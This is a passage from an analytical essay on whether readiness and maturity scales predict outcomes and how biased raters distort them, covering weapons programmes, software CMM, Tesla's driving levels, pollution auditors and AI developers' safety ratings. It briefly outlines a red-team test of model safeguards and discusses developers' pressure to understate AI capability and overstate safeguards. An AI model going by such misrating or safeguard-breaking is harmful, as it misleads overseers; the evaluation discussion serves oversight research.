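Optimism could also explain some of the difference in results. GAO notes that programme managers are judged mainly on keeping their funding, which encourages low cost estimates and hopeful schedules. A manager optimistic enough to start with an unready technology may well have underestimated everything else too. Making that manager wait for level 7 would fix only the mistake about the technology.

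The mature programmes may also have been easier, since a modest upgrade can use proven parts more often than an ambitious new system can. GAO did not try to trace each overrun to its cause, and one of its own cases shows why this matters. WIN-T, a mobile communications network for the US Army, entered development in 2003 with only 3 of its 12 critical technologies even close to maturity. By late 2006 its estimated development cost had risen by 61 per cent, and the expected time to first use had grown from 78 months to 133. But the Army had meanwhile made two changes that mature technology would not have prevented: it had decided that the network must also serve a new family of combat vehicles, which required much smaller and lighter equipment, and it had taken $655 million from the programme to pay for more urgent wartime needs.

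The levels themselves are uncertain as well. In most cases GAO did not validate what the programme offices told it, and it could not always reconstruct how mature a technology had been years before. If an office rates its technology after a long delay, knowing about the delay may lead it to remember the technology as less ready than it seemed at the time and give it a lower level.

### A narrower benefit

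A later statistical study, *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015), examined 37 weapon systems to test two pieces of GAO's advice. The first was to start development with mature technologies. Systems that did so had smaller delays, but the study found no effect on cost. The second was to have a stable design, which GAO judges by whether engineers have finished at least 90 per cent of the drawings by the design review, about midway through development. Systems that followed this advice did better on both delays and cost.

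Katz's dissertation also reports a lack of evidence that the Defense Department's own maturity guidance affected cost or schedule. This is awkward because Congress wrote the department's minimum of level 6 into law. GAO's figure of 8.4 per cent is more favourable to level 6, but it comes from about a dozen programmes.

Earlier conference slides had given a different result on cost. In *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012) reported that higher technology maturity went with both smaller delays and lower growth in unit cost. They grouped 32 systems by maturity before fitting curves, and the fit was almost perfect (0.99 out of 1 for both delays and cost). But a curve can pass very close to the averages of a few groups even when the systems within each group differ widely. More than half of the systems were also still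 in progress, so their final costs were unknown.

This work is also not an independent check on GAO. The early analysis took its data from GAO's annual reports, and more than 20 of its 32 systems were among the 62 that GAO reviewed in 2007. If programme offices misreported their levels, the same errors probably affected both. *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, a set of slides on major programmes from 2007 to 2017, also reports a correlation between the maturity of the whole system and schedule growth. Alexander (2017) found that most models for predicting cost and schedule from measures like TRLs used limited data or covered only a few kinds of technology.

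Level 7 in particular might reduce delays because, to reach it, engineers have to build a prototype of the system and try it in realistic conditions. *The Effects of System Prototype Demonstrations on Weapon Systems* (Copeland, Holzer and colleagues, 2015) points out that such a demonstration can expose problems both in the parts and in fitting them together. The Pentagon has not always favoured prototypes. In the 1950s the prevailing opinion was that they were wasteful because they did not represent the final design, and in the 1960s many people expected computer analysis to replace them. Policy turned back towards prototypes in 1971 under the slogan "Fly-Before-Buy".

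Azizian and colleagues found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and either system quality or programme performance, as Olechowski and colleagues report. That is roughly what we should expect if the benefit comes from building and testing, because a programme can hold an assessment, learn that its technology is at level 5, and go ahead anyway. It is also possible that officials assess the riskiest programmes most carefully, which would hide a real benefit. Either way, the finding doesn't contradict GAO's, because GAO compared programmes by the level they had reached.

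GAO's 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* still recommended that even programmes meant to deliver quickly should start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed. The evidence supports this advice reasonably well as a way to avoid delays, but it is much less certain that it saves money.

### Software companies that climbed the levels

The strongest evidence for the CMM comes from a single major IT firm. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 of the firm's software products and found that those made at higher levels of maturity had better quality. The more mature processes took extra work, but having fewer defects to fix saved more work than they added, so projects needed less time and effort overall.

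*Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) reports that a 1 per cent improvement in maturity went with a 1.589 per cent increase in quality. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because CMM levels are ordinal and "1 per cent more mature" has no fixed meaning. If the level numbers are taken literally, going from level 1 to level 2 is a 100 per cent improvement and going from level 4 to level 5 is only 25 per cent, although the model does not define the first step as four times as big.

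Differences between companies cannot distort a comparison made within one company. But Agrawal and Chari describe products that the firm had developed over 12 years, and in that time a software firm is likely to buy better tools and hire more experienced people, which could explain some of the improvement. A comparison within one company also doesn't show a customer choosing between two bidders whether the one with the higher level will do better work.

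Estimates of the savings vary widely. *Climbing the SEI CMM Makes a Difference on Software Projects* (Rifkin, 2001) reports on the Software Engineering Institute's own study, which found that in the median case a typical business application could save 75 per cent of its development expenses, 75 per cent of its errors and 10 months by moving from level 1 to level 2. *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort* (Clark, 2000) used data from 161 projects and found that moving up one level can reduce effort by between 4 and 11 per cent. Even at 11 per cent a level, moving from level 1 to level 5 would save about 37 per cent of effort, which is about half the percentage saving in development expenses that Rifkin reports for the first step.

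Clark's method probably explains much of the difference. He notes that organisations often make many improvements at once, so managers can't tell how much is due to a more mature process. He tried to separate that effect from the others, so his figure is the better guide to the level's own effect, which is modest but not trivial. On a project that needs 100 people for a year, 4 to 11 per cent is the work of 4 to 11 people.

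Companies' own accounts tend to be much more positive. In the results that Agrawal and Chari collect, Motorola's defects fell from 890 per million lines of code at level 2 to about 126 at level 5, and Boeing Australia cut its work by 60 per cent after improving its processes. These figures may well be accurate, but a company that spent years climbing the levels without benefit would be unlikely to publish that. Another study in the same review found no significant relationship between process improvements and development costs.

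### What 37 level 5 projects can show

Agrawal and Chari's study covers 37 projects at four companies, all at level 5. They measured effort in person-days, time in calendar days, and quality by the number of defects that customers found in the first three months of use. Only the size of the software made a difference, out of a long list of factors that included the skill of the team, deadline pressure and changes to the customer's requirements. When size rose by 1 per cent, effort rose by 0.61 per cent, defects by 0.3 per cent and time by 0.27 per cent.

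They conclude that a highly mature process makes results more uniform, because factors that upset other companies' projects no longer matter much. If true, this would be valuable to customers, since a predictable supplier is easier to plan around. But every project in the sample was at level 5, so the study cannot show that projects at level 3 would have been less predictable. For comparison, they had to use other researchers' older data. And in a sample of 37, with some data missing, a factor can matter quite a lot without being statistically significant.

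Their main evidence of predictability is that a model based on size alone predicted effort and time to within about 12 per cent on average, compared with 36 per cent for the best model in a study of European Space Agency data. The 12 per cent figure looks too low. The average project had about 360,000 lines of code, but the published equation implies that a typical one had only about 86,000, so a few must have been huge. Size also left about a third of the variation in effort unexplained. When projects vary this much, errors in person-days should usually be well above 12 per cent.

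The most likely explanation is that Agrawal and Chari, who fitted their model to logarithms, calculated its errors on logarithms too. For a project that took 1,350 person-days, a 12 per cent error in the logarithm means predicting about 570 or about 3,200. If this is what happened, the comparison with the older models is unfair, and the case that level 5 projects are unusually predictable mostly disappears.

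The sample has other weaknesses, most of which the authors acknowledge. Of the 141 companies at level 5 worldwide, these four were the ones willing to take part, and they chose which projects to submit. A company is more likely to open its records if they are in good order. All the data were self-reported, though the companies' tracking tools and review procedures probably limited the errors.

### The survey in which level 5 did worst

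Koch, however, reports on a survey of 89 applications by Reasoning, a firm that inspected software automatically. On average, companies that placed themselves on a CMM level had as many defects in their code as companies that did not. Companies at level 5 had the highest defect rates.

This is weak evidence against the model, partly because the companies stated their own levels and some may have exaggerated. Koch also doesn't say how many of the 89 applications came from level 5 companies, how much worse those applications were, or whether they were more complicated than the rest. The defects an inspection tool finds in code also differ from the failures customers notice, which Agrawal and Chari counted.

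Reasoning then sent the code back to the developers for repairs and tested it again. The code from CMM companies had improved, while the code from the others had not. That fits the model rather well, since a mature organisation is supposed to be good at learning from its mistakes. A supplier with a high level may therefore be worth having if somebody tests its work and sends back the results. Without such testing, the survey gives customers no reason to expect better code.

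Companies at higher levels may also do better because stronger companies are more likely to reach those levels. Climbing to level 5 takes about seven years on average, so a company has to be stable and fairly prosperous to finish, and such companies may write good software anyway. A struggling competitor that hurried to the same level would not necessarily get the same results. Together, the studies suggest that a company that works its way up honestly will probably improve on its own past record. They offer much less evidence on whether a buyer should prefer a level 5 bidder to a level 3 one, which is what many buyers used the levels to decide.

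### What would count as evidence for AI

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study for AI, whether of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, other companies' thresholds, or the scores outsiders give to frontier safety frameworks. The closest thing is a comparison by OpenAI, in which Astra, the first model it rated Critical, refused far more requests for help with cyberattacks than an earlier model did. The stricter rating went with stronger safeguards here, but the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI both chose the rating and ran the tests.

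The obvious study would score each company's framework and count its later incidents. With only a dozen or so companies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, to be unlikely to arise by chance. The study could therefore easily miss a moderate benefit from higher scores.

Raw incident counts would be misleading anyway. Developers put the strongest safeguards on their most capable models, so those models might be involved in more incidents than weaker ones even if the safeguards work well. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards. A developer that monitors its models closely will also find incidents that a careless one misses, which will make it look worse.

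These frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, but catastrophes are too rare to be much help in judging whether higher levels go with better results. If each release of a new model carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which almost everyone would consider intolerable, there would still be about a one in five chance of thirty releases in a row without one. A clean record over a few years could therefore be due to good safeguards or to luck.

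Direct tests of the safeguards would be more informative. Comparing Anthropic's Fable with the less guarded Mythos would remove most of the differences that make OpenAI's comparison unreliable. An outside team could spend equal time trying to get dangerous help from each version, and record how often it succeeded and how long it took to succeed the first time. The team should also send harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Repeating this at several companies would show regulators whether higher-graded safeguards take longer to break.

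RAND's security levels would be even easier to test in principle, because a company could hire a team as capable as the attackers its level describes and have them try to steal a model's weights. That test is affordable at level 3, but nobody is likely to pay for one at level 5.

Researchers could learn from incidents only if companies used the same definition of an incident, counted near misses, and published how much people use each model, so that researchers could compare rates instead of totals. They could then follow each company before and after it adopted stricter safeguards, as Harter and colleagues followed one firm's products, and compare it with companies that changed nothing in the same period. Somebody would also have to record each level on the day the company assigns it, to avoid the problem GAO had when it reconstructed levels years later from the memories of people who already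 knew the results.

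## Which way do raters push the level?

Most of the levels in those studies came from people with a stake in the result. A programme manager who needs level 6 to get funding wants a high rating, and a carmaker that needs a permit once its product reaches Level 3 wants a low one. Honest mistakes alone would make some levels too high and others too low, but these incentives give each rater a reason to err in one direction.

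### Optimism at the weapons gates

Managers usually reward high technology readiness levels (TRLs) by choosing, funding and approving the technologies that have them. An engineering manager at John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that when TRLs help decide between technologies, "the person who favors the technology" inevitably reads the scale more generously than everyone else. That person often knows the technology best, so organisations sometimes have to let technology leads rate their own work. Some leads may exaggerate on purpose to win resources or avoid scrutiny. Others may be optimistic, or reluctant to admit that years of effort have produced less than they hoped.

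GAO calls optimism "pervasive" in acquisition programmes. It warns in its guide that managers may accept an immature technology because its promised performance helps them win funding, and that contractors may overrate their technologies, especially before the government awards a contract. If contractors do overrate more before the award, the incentive to win it probably matters more than temperament, since a naturally optimistic engineer would be just as optimistic afterwards.

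There is still fairly little direct evidence that TRLs are inflated. It consists mainly of interviews and expert opinion, and nobody seems to have had independent assessors re-rate a large sample of technologies. GAO's guide mentions a weather satellite programme in which one technology turned out to be less mature than first thought once the contractor had tested it further. But officials went ahead with that programme even though only one of its 14 critical technologies was mature at the start, so they had little need to inflate the levels.

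### A submarine with two critical technologies

A programme can also look more mature than it is if its managers leave a technology off the list of things to rate. GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine*, published in December 2017, describes how this happened in a $128 billion programme to build 12 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. A team of Navy managers and technical staff assessed the design in 2015 and named only two critical technologies. One removed carbon dioxide from the air on board, and the other was a classified set of components called the Stern Area System.

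GAO thought that four more technologies met its definition of critical:

- the electric drive, which differed from those on earlier Navy ships and submarines
- the nuclear reactor, which had to last the submarine's whole life without refuelling
- the propulsor, which replaces a propeller, together with the rudder and other parts around it
- the compartment that holds and launches the missiles

Because the Navy had not called these technologies critical, it had not given them levels either.

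The Navy's team had used a narrower definition, under which a critical technology also had to be a "technology development effort", a term the team never defined. The electric drive was new and necessary, but the team left it out because it decided the drive was not a development effort. It excluded the propulsor partly for the same reason, although other documents from the programme office described the propulsor's performance as a technology development effort. The team did not assess the reactor because a separate office, Naval Reactors, was responsible for it.

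The Navy could partly defend its assessment. The Pentagon had approved the plan for it, and a 2011 memo had told assessors to concentrate on technology rather than engineering and integration. The programme was also managing the risks of three of the four technologies under another heading. But GAO found that the same memo told programmes to use the Pentagon's broader definition of a critical technology.

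Naming the electric drive in the assessment would probably not have stopped the programme, because officials at Naval Reactors rated its main component at level 6, the Pentagon's minimum. The omission mattered more to Congress, which relied on the assessment to learn how risky the submarine was. The next required report on the technologies was not due until after May 2020, and by then the Navy planned to have requested another $8.7 billion to build the first submarine.

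The Navy did report a low level, 4, for the Stern Area System, so the programme needed a waiver to pass Milestone B, the official start of a major programme, in January 2017. One of the system's components had no backup. If it failed, the Navy planned to build the submarine without that capability.

In a later review, *Columbia Class Submarine* (2024), GAO expected the first submarine to arrive more than a year late and cost hundreds of millions of dollars more than planned. By July 2026 the submarine was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date, according to GAO. The 2024 review mentions persistent design and construction problems, which may or may not have come from the technologies the Navy left unrated.

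### What happens when the gate opens

A waiver lets a programme proceed below the minimum level, so nobody has to misstate its level. Easy waivers should therefore make ratings more honest, although they also make the minimum less meaningful. Olechowski and colleagues report that BP requires 15 people to sign a waiver, including engineers, independent verifiers and vice presidents. In the US Department of Defense, the official in charge of the milestone decided whether to grant a waiver after considering the manager's plan for reducing the risk. The other organisations in the study had no formal waiver procedure, though technologies often missed the minimum.

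Congress used to make waivers embarrassing. U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016) required a certification before Milestone B. An official could waive it, but the programme's budget documents then had to include a prominent statement that the programme had not met the conditions.

In December 2024 Congress removed the certification, the waiver and the warning. Under the current U.S. Code, the official must confirm having considered a list of factors, including a demonstration in a relevant environment, and must send Congress a written record within 15 days of approving the programme. An official who finds the evidence weak can apparently still approve the programme without asking for an exemption.

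Where there is no clear minimum level, managers have less reason to inflate a level, but also less reason to find out what it is. The Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and urgently needed equipment has no clear minimum, and it shows signs of both effects. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes entered it between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies, some of them at level 3 or 4. Their managers evidently felt able to start with technologies at those levels. But 11 programmes began without naming any critical technologies. One of them, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, named none until seven years after it joined the faster route, and several of those were immature.

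### Tesla's two audiences

Carmakers can have reasons to push the level up or down, because a higher level of driving automation can attract customers but also bring regulation. The usual scale comes from the engineering society SAE International (2021), whose chart shows how each level divides the work between the car and the person in the driver's seat.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person must do |
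|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drive and supervise constantly |
| 1 | Helps with steering, or with braking and acceleration | Drive and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Helps with steering, braking and acceleration together | Drive and supervise constantly |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Take over when the feature asks |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing while the feature is driving |
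| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing while the feature is driving |

The most important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the chart, says that features at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task. Below Level 3, the person is still the driver, even if the car does nearly all the steering.

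The scale therefore ranks how much of the job the car takes over, not how well it drives. A car might cross a city without a mistake and still be at Level 2 because its maker requires constant supervision. This gives a carmaker unusual control over its rating. It can stay at Level 2 by keeping the driver responsible, whereas an engineer has to build and test something to reach a higher TRL.

Level 3 is burdensome in California because a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can operate Level 3 cars on public roads. In late 2020 the DMV asked Tesla about a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which included a feature for driving on city streets. Tesla replied that the software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris or bad weather, among other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving"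 software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021).

Tesla also classed the city feature as Level 2 and said it would stay at that level after full release. In a December 2020 letter quoted by The Deep Dive, the company said it did not expect any change that would "shift the responsibility" for the whole driving task to the car.

That same month, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in an interview that he was "extremely confident" that the company's cars would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021, Ars Technica reported. The department noticed the difference and, according to Electrek, asked Tesla's director of Autopilot software to comment on Musk's prediction "from an engineering perspective". The cars did not reach Level 5 in 2021.

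The dispute over Tesla's marketing lasted much longer. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla had broken state law by misleadingly using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department gave Tesla a chance to fix the problem before any penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025), so the company entered 2026 having to change its marketing or be penalized.

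The low rating was probably correct rather than understated, because a car that cannot respond to an ambulance needs a driver who is paying attention. Tesla exaggerated to the public. Some drivers may have misunderstood what the levels meant, but Tesla's lawyers evidently understood them, since they used SAE's terms precisely when writing to the regulator.

The case does show that a company can describe the same technology modestly to regulators who may impose duties and ambitiously to potential buyers. A clearer example of understatement would be a carmaker that believed its software could drive alone but kept a nominal supervisor to avoid needing a permit. The regulator would have trouble proving the understatement because the car would meet the definition of Level 2.

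### How many levels a biased rater can make believable

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a reader can learn from someone who knows the truth but wants to slant it. In the standard version of their model, a technology's true quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The rater knows the number and sends a report that the reader cannot check. The reader then decides how much to rely on the technology.

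The reader wants reliance to equal quality and loses the square of any difference. The rater wants reliance to exceed quality by a fixed amount, *b*, and loses the square of any difference from that target. If *b* is 0.05 and the true quality is 0.60, the rater wants the reader to act as if quality were 0.65.

Exact reports can't work when the rater wants a little more reliance than the reader does. If the reader believed them, the rater would add 0.05 to every number. The reader would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the rater would add 0.10, and so on. Broad levels can avoid this, because moving up a whole level may bring far more reliance than the rater wants.

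Suppose the reader treats every technology at a level as if it were in the middle of that level. A rater whose technology is exactly on the boundary between two levels must then find them equally attractive, or raters just to one side would switch. Call the width of the lower level *w* and the width of the upper one *W*. The midpoints are *w*/2 below the boundary and *W*/2 above it, and the rater's target is *b* above it. The two midpoints are equally far from the target when:

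*w*/2 + *b* = *W*/2 − *b*, so *W* = *w* + 4*b*

Each level therefore has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* levels and the lowest has width *w*, the widths add up to the whole range when:

*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

The lowest level must have some width, so 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1. The maximum number of credible levels is the largest whole number *N* that satisfies this.

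With *b* at 0.05, a scale can have at most three levels, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 is 0.6. Four levels would give 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. With *b* at 0.01, the maximum is seven levels, because seven give 0.84 and eight give 1.12. Nine levels, as on the TRL scale, require *b* to be below 1/144, which is one-sixteenth of a level if the levels are evenly spaced. A rater with a slightly larger bias could still use all nine labels, but the reader could not reliably tell the nine levels apart.

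A report is more informative when the level it names covers a narrower range. In the three-level example, the widths from lowest to highest are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the top level covers more than half of the range. If the rater wants a high level, a report of the top level therefore reveals little, and a report of the lowest level reveals much more. If a high level is burdensome and the rater wants a low one, the bottom level is the widest and a report of the top level is the most informative.

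These numbers are only an illustration. TRLs are ordinal, so measuring a bias as a fraction of their range requires assuming distances between the levels. The formula also gives only a maximum, because there is always another possible outcome where the reader ignores every report and the rater has no reason to make an informative one.

Some of the model's assumptions are too pessimistic. Assessors can often inspect the test records behind a TRL, and a rater may fear a penalty for lying or want the reader to trust later ratings. Any of these can make more levels credible.

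Other assumptions make it too optimistic. One is that the reader knows exactly how biased the rater is and therefore cannot be fooled, but false Capability Maturity Model ratings did fool some customers. Another is that the rater knows the truth, but an AI developer may be unsure what its own model can do.

The model also assumes that the rater always wants the same small increase. But if a real gate requires level 6, a manager gains little by rating a level 2 technology as level 3 and a great deal by rating a level 5 technology as level 6. If gates cause inflated ratings, most of the inflation should occur just below the required level.

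A short scale is still more robust than a long one. Two levels can be credible with any bias below 0.25, which is 36 times the limit for nine levels. This gives some support to AI frameworks that use a few thresholds instead of many, as long as developers are not too biased about the few that matter.

### The pressure inside Anthropic

The best evidence of that bias comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, the next thresholds were for models that could give more dangerous help with weapons or automate AI research. People generally understood that crossing them would require Anthropic to protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers.

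Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Yet the company's leaders thought a model might well reach the thresholds within two years. Explaining the rewrite, Karnofsky reported enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, an incentive Williams and Freund also describe. He also felt pressure to declare that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. But he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

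Karnofsky's account deserves some weight because it is awkward for his employer. But he was also arguing to end the commitments that caused the pressure, which gave him a reason to emphasise it. His assurance about the company's decisions is weaker evidence, because someone working under pressure is not well placed to judge whether it has affected a close decision, and outsiders cannot easily check. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still decides what to redact from its reports. They add that the company lost some observers' trust with the rewrite, because many had taken its promise to pause as binding.

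Anthropic has also accepted a burdensome level it could have argued against, as when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Karnofsky says that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so if anything it had rated the model too cautiously.

The difference may come from how much a rating disrupts the lab. By May 2025 Anthropic could implement the ASL-3 safeguards, so the rating meant extra work and some annoyed customers. A rating at the next level could have stopped its work. Labs should therefore be most tempted to understate the level at the highest thresholds, where the danger is also greatest.

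Unclear evidence makes the temptation harder to resist. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a developer can't show whether a model's risk is low or high. Anthropic's old policy put the burden of proof on those who wanted to release a model, but employees under pressure still had to decide when they had shown enough.

Nobody at another leading AI company seems to have published a comparable account. That is only weak evidence that the pressure is absent elsewhere, because employees who feel it have few reasons to describe it in public. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is some evidence that companies don't always understate the level. But a low rating would have been hard to defend so soon after the Hugging Face break-in, and the Critical rating was much less burdensome because OpenAI approved Astra's safeguards at the same time.

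### Two ratings that make release easier

A developer that wants to release a model gains from understating its danger and overstating its safeguards, and Karnofsky felt pressure to do both. Capability ratings should therefore tend to drift down and safeguard ratings up.

The two errors are worse together because either is enough to lead the developer to release a dangerous model. Suppose a model is over the threshold and its safeguards are too weak. If the developer has a 10 per cent chance of getting each judgement wrong, and the errors are independent, it has a 19 per cent chance of releasing the model. If pressure raises the chance of each error to 30 per cent, the chance of release rises to 51 per cent. The errors may well overlap, since the same people often make both judgements, but even if they always occurred together, the chance of release would be 30 per cent.

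Other incentives can push the ratings the opposite way. A model that is dangerously good at hacking is also impressive, and a company might want investors or customers to know that. Like Tesla, the company would face one audience that imposes duties and another that pays for ability. Publishing can also restrain claims about safeguards. According to Karnofsky, after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 protections, staff who considered changing them were often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

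Anthropic's remedy was to attach fewer consequences to the rating. Since February 2026, its policy has required regular Risk Reports on its models but no longer implies that the company will pause if it cannot keep the risk acceptably low. Karnofsky argues that staff can describe risks more honestly when doing so does not trigger a penalty they consider unreasonable. Congress had made a similar change to the weapons gate when it replaced certification with a duty to consider the evidence.

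In the Crawford and Sobel model, this reduces the bias, *b*. Some bias will remain, because a frightening report could still attract regulators and worry customers, but more of the report should be believable. The disadvantage is that the rating then has less effect. Williams and Freund expect a report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending the release to draw a much weaker public reaction than a pause would.

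## Does outside assessment keep levels accurate?

Anthropic tried to make its ratings more honest by attaching fewer consequences to them. Another remedy is to have an outside assessor do the rating. People who favour this think a scale's wording matters less than who picks the assessor, who pays, whether anyone checks the assessor's work, and what happens to those who misreport. The evidence supports them fairly well, except that an assessor the company picks and pays may be little more accurate than the company itself.

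### What changed in 2007

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) looks like a good test of this view. After the Defense Department found that suppliers worked below their appraised levels, the sponsors of the model's successor, CMMI, kept the five levels and mostly changed the rules for appraisals and ratings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reforms limited ratings to three years and required the lead appraiser to come from outside the company, although other team members could still come from inside it. Each appraisal also needed a statement naming the projects examined, their share of all projects, and the part of the company that had earned the rating.

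The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which had not wanted to police the ratings, now had to review each result before a company could announce it or use it in a bid. Suppliers who wanted the Defense Department to consider a recent appraisal had to post the statement on SEI's website, where government buyers could check it.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the changes had "significantly improved" the integrity of appraisals, but they gave no figures. They worked for or advised the department that sponsored the reforms, and their article appeared in the summer of 2007, before the old version had gone out of use. The obvious test was to compare suppliers' ratings with their performance again a few years later, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

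The reforms probably worked best against old ratings and vague claims, because a buyer can check a date or the name of a division. They could do less about a supplier that followed its procedures for the appraisal and then dropped them. Under the new version, organisations were supposed to use their standard processes from the start of every project, but an appraiser who visits every three years will not see most of those projects. The supplier still hired the lead appraiser, who had a reason to keep the client happy.

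### A trial with polluting factories

Factories in western India provide much better evidence of how much that matters. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors, because government inspections seemed to have failed. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

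The written rules were strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

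Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
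- Technical experts made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it, as one would expect if auditors wanted their clients to pass without attracting attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, to roughly 6 per cent of audits. Some auditors worked for plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

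The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them and would now find out how much they polluted.

This is close to an ideal test of the institutional view, because the pollution limits stayed the same and only the arrangements around them changed. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

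Pollution is also easier to recheck than most maturity levels. A second team can measure the same chimney, and a large difference between the two readings is hard to explain without dishonesty. But two honest assessors can disagree about whether a company has "defined" its software process, so a different result on a recheck is weaker evidence that someone was dishonest.

A second experiment suggests that inspecting more often may not be enough to reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the project by the same researchers, describes how they sent retired government staff to inspect a random half of the plants. Inspections roughly doubled, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary analysis. The researchers attribute this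 to citations still being several steps away from a penalty.

### A score of 104 that should have been minus 142

American defence contractors often assess their own cybersecurity. Since 2017, those that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow a federal standard with 110 requirements. Contractors start with 110 points and lose 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement they miss, down to a minimum of −203.

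In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company its real score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the government's system for another 11 months and corrected it only after receiving a subpoena. The company admitted these facts in a $4.6 million settlement in March 2025, according to the Massachusetts U.S. Attorney's Office's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

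The two scores are 246 points apart on a scale that spans 313. The original 104 may have been a lie or a very careless mistake, but after July 2022 the company knew that an outsider disagreed. The company settled under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to correct its score after a lower outside assessment.

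The consultant's assessment was apparently much more accurate than MORSECORP's own, but the government still saw a score of 104 because the consultant reported to the company. The government learned the truth from an employee, whom Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* identifies as the company's head of security, who sued in January 2023. The law gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, and this whistleblower's share was $851,000.

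### When a false score pays

Whether a penalty deters a company depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the size of the penalty. Suppose a false score is worth *G* to a contractor, the chance of getting caught is *p*, and the total penalty is *F*. A contractor that cares only about money does better by reporting honestly when:

*p* × *F* > *G*

The whistleblower alleged that MORSECORP had won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars through false statements about its security. If, for illustration, the contracts were worth $30 million and the profit was 10 per cent, *G* would be $3 million. With a penalty of $4.6 million, a false score loses money on average only if the chance of getting caught is above 65 per cent. The government's largest settlements of this kind were about $11 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025).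 Even with that penalty, the chance must be above 27 per cent.

This may overstate the temptation, because the contractor could perhaps have fixed its security and won the same contracts honestly. A false score would then gain it only the money it saved by not making the fixes. The US Small Business Administration estimates that meeting the requirements can cost a small firm up to $594,000 in total. With *G* at $594,000 and a penalty of $4.6 million, the contractor does better by reporting honestly if the chance of getting caught is above 13 per cent.

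The real chance is probably lower than that. By April 2025 the Justice Department had reached nine settlements under the cyber-fraud programme it began in 2021, and Arnold & Porter count MORSECORP's as only the third to focus on this standard. If just 100 contractors overstated their scores in those years, about 3 per cent of them paid settlements. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed about $20 million to deter a firm saving $594,000, and $100 million to deter one that stood to gain $3 million.

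The False Claims Act allows triple damages, so a court that treated the whole $30 million as the government's loss could award $90 million. That is nearly enough to deter false scores, but settlements are far smaller. Many contractors will report honestly even when a false score would make them more money, because they worry about their reputations and future contracts. But fines alone are too rare to keep scores accurate.

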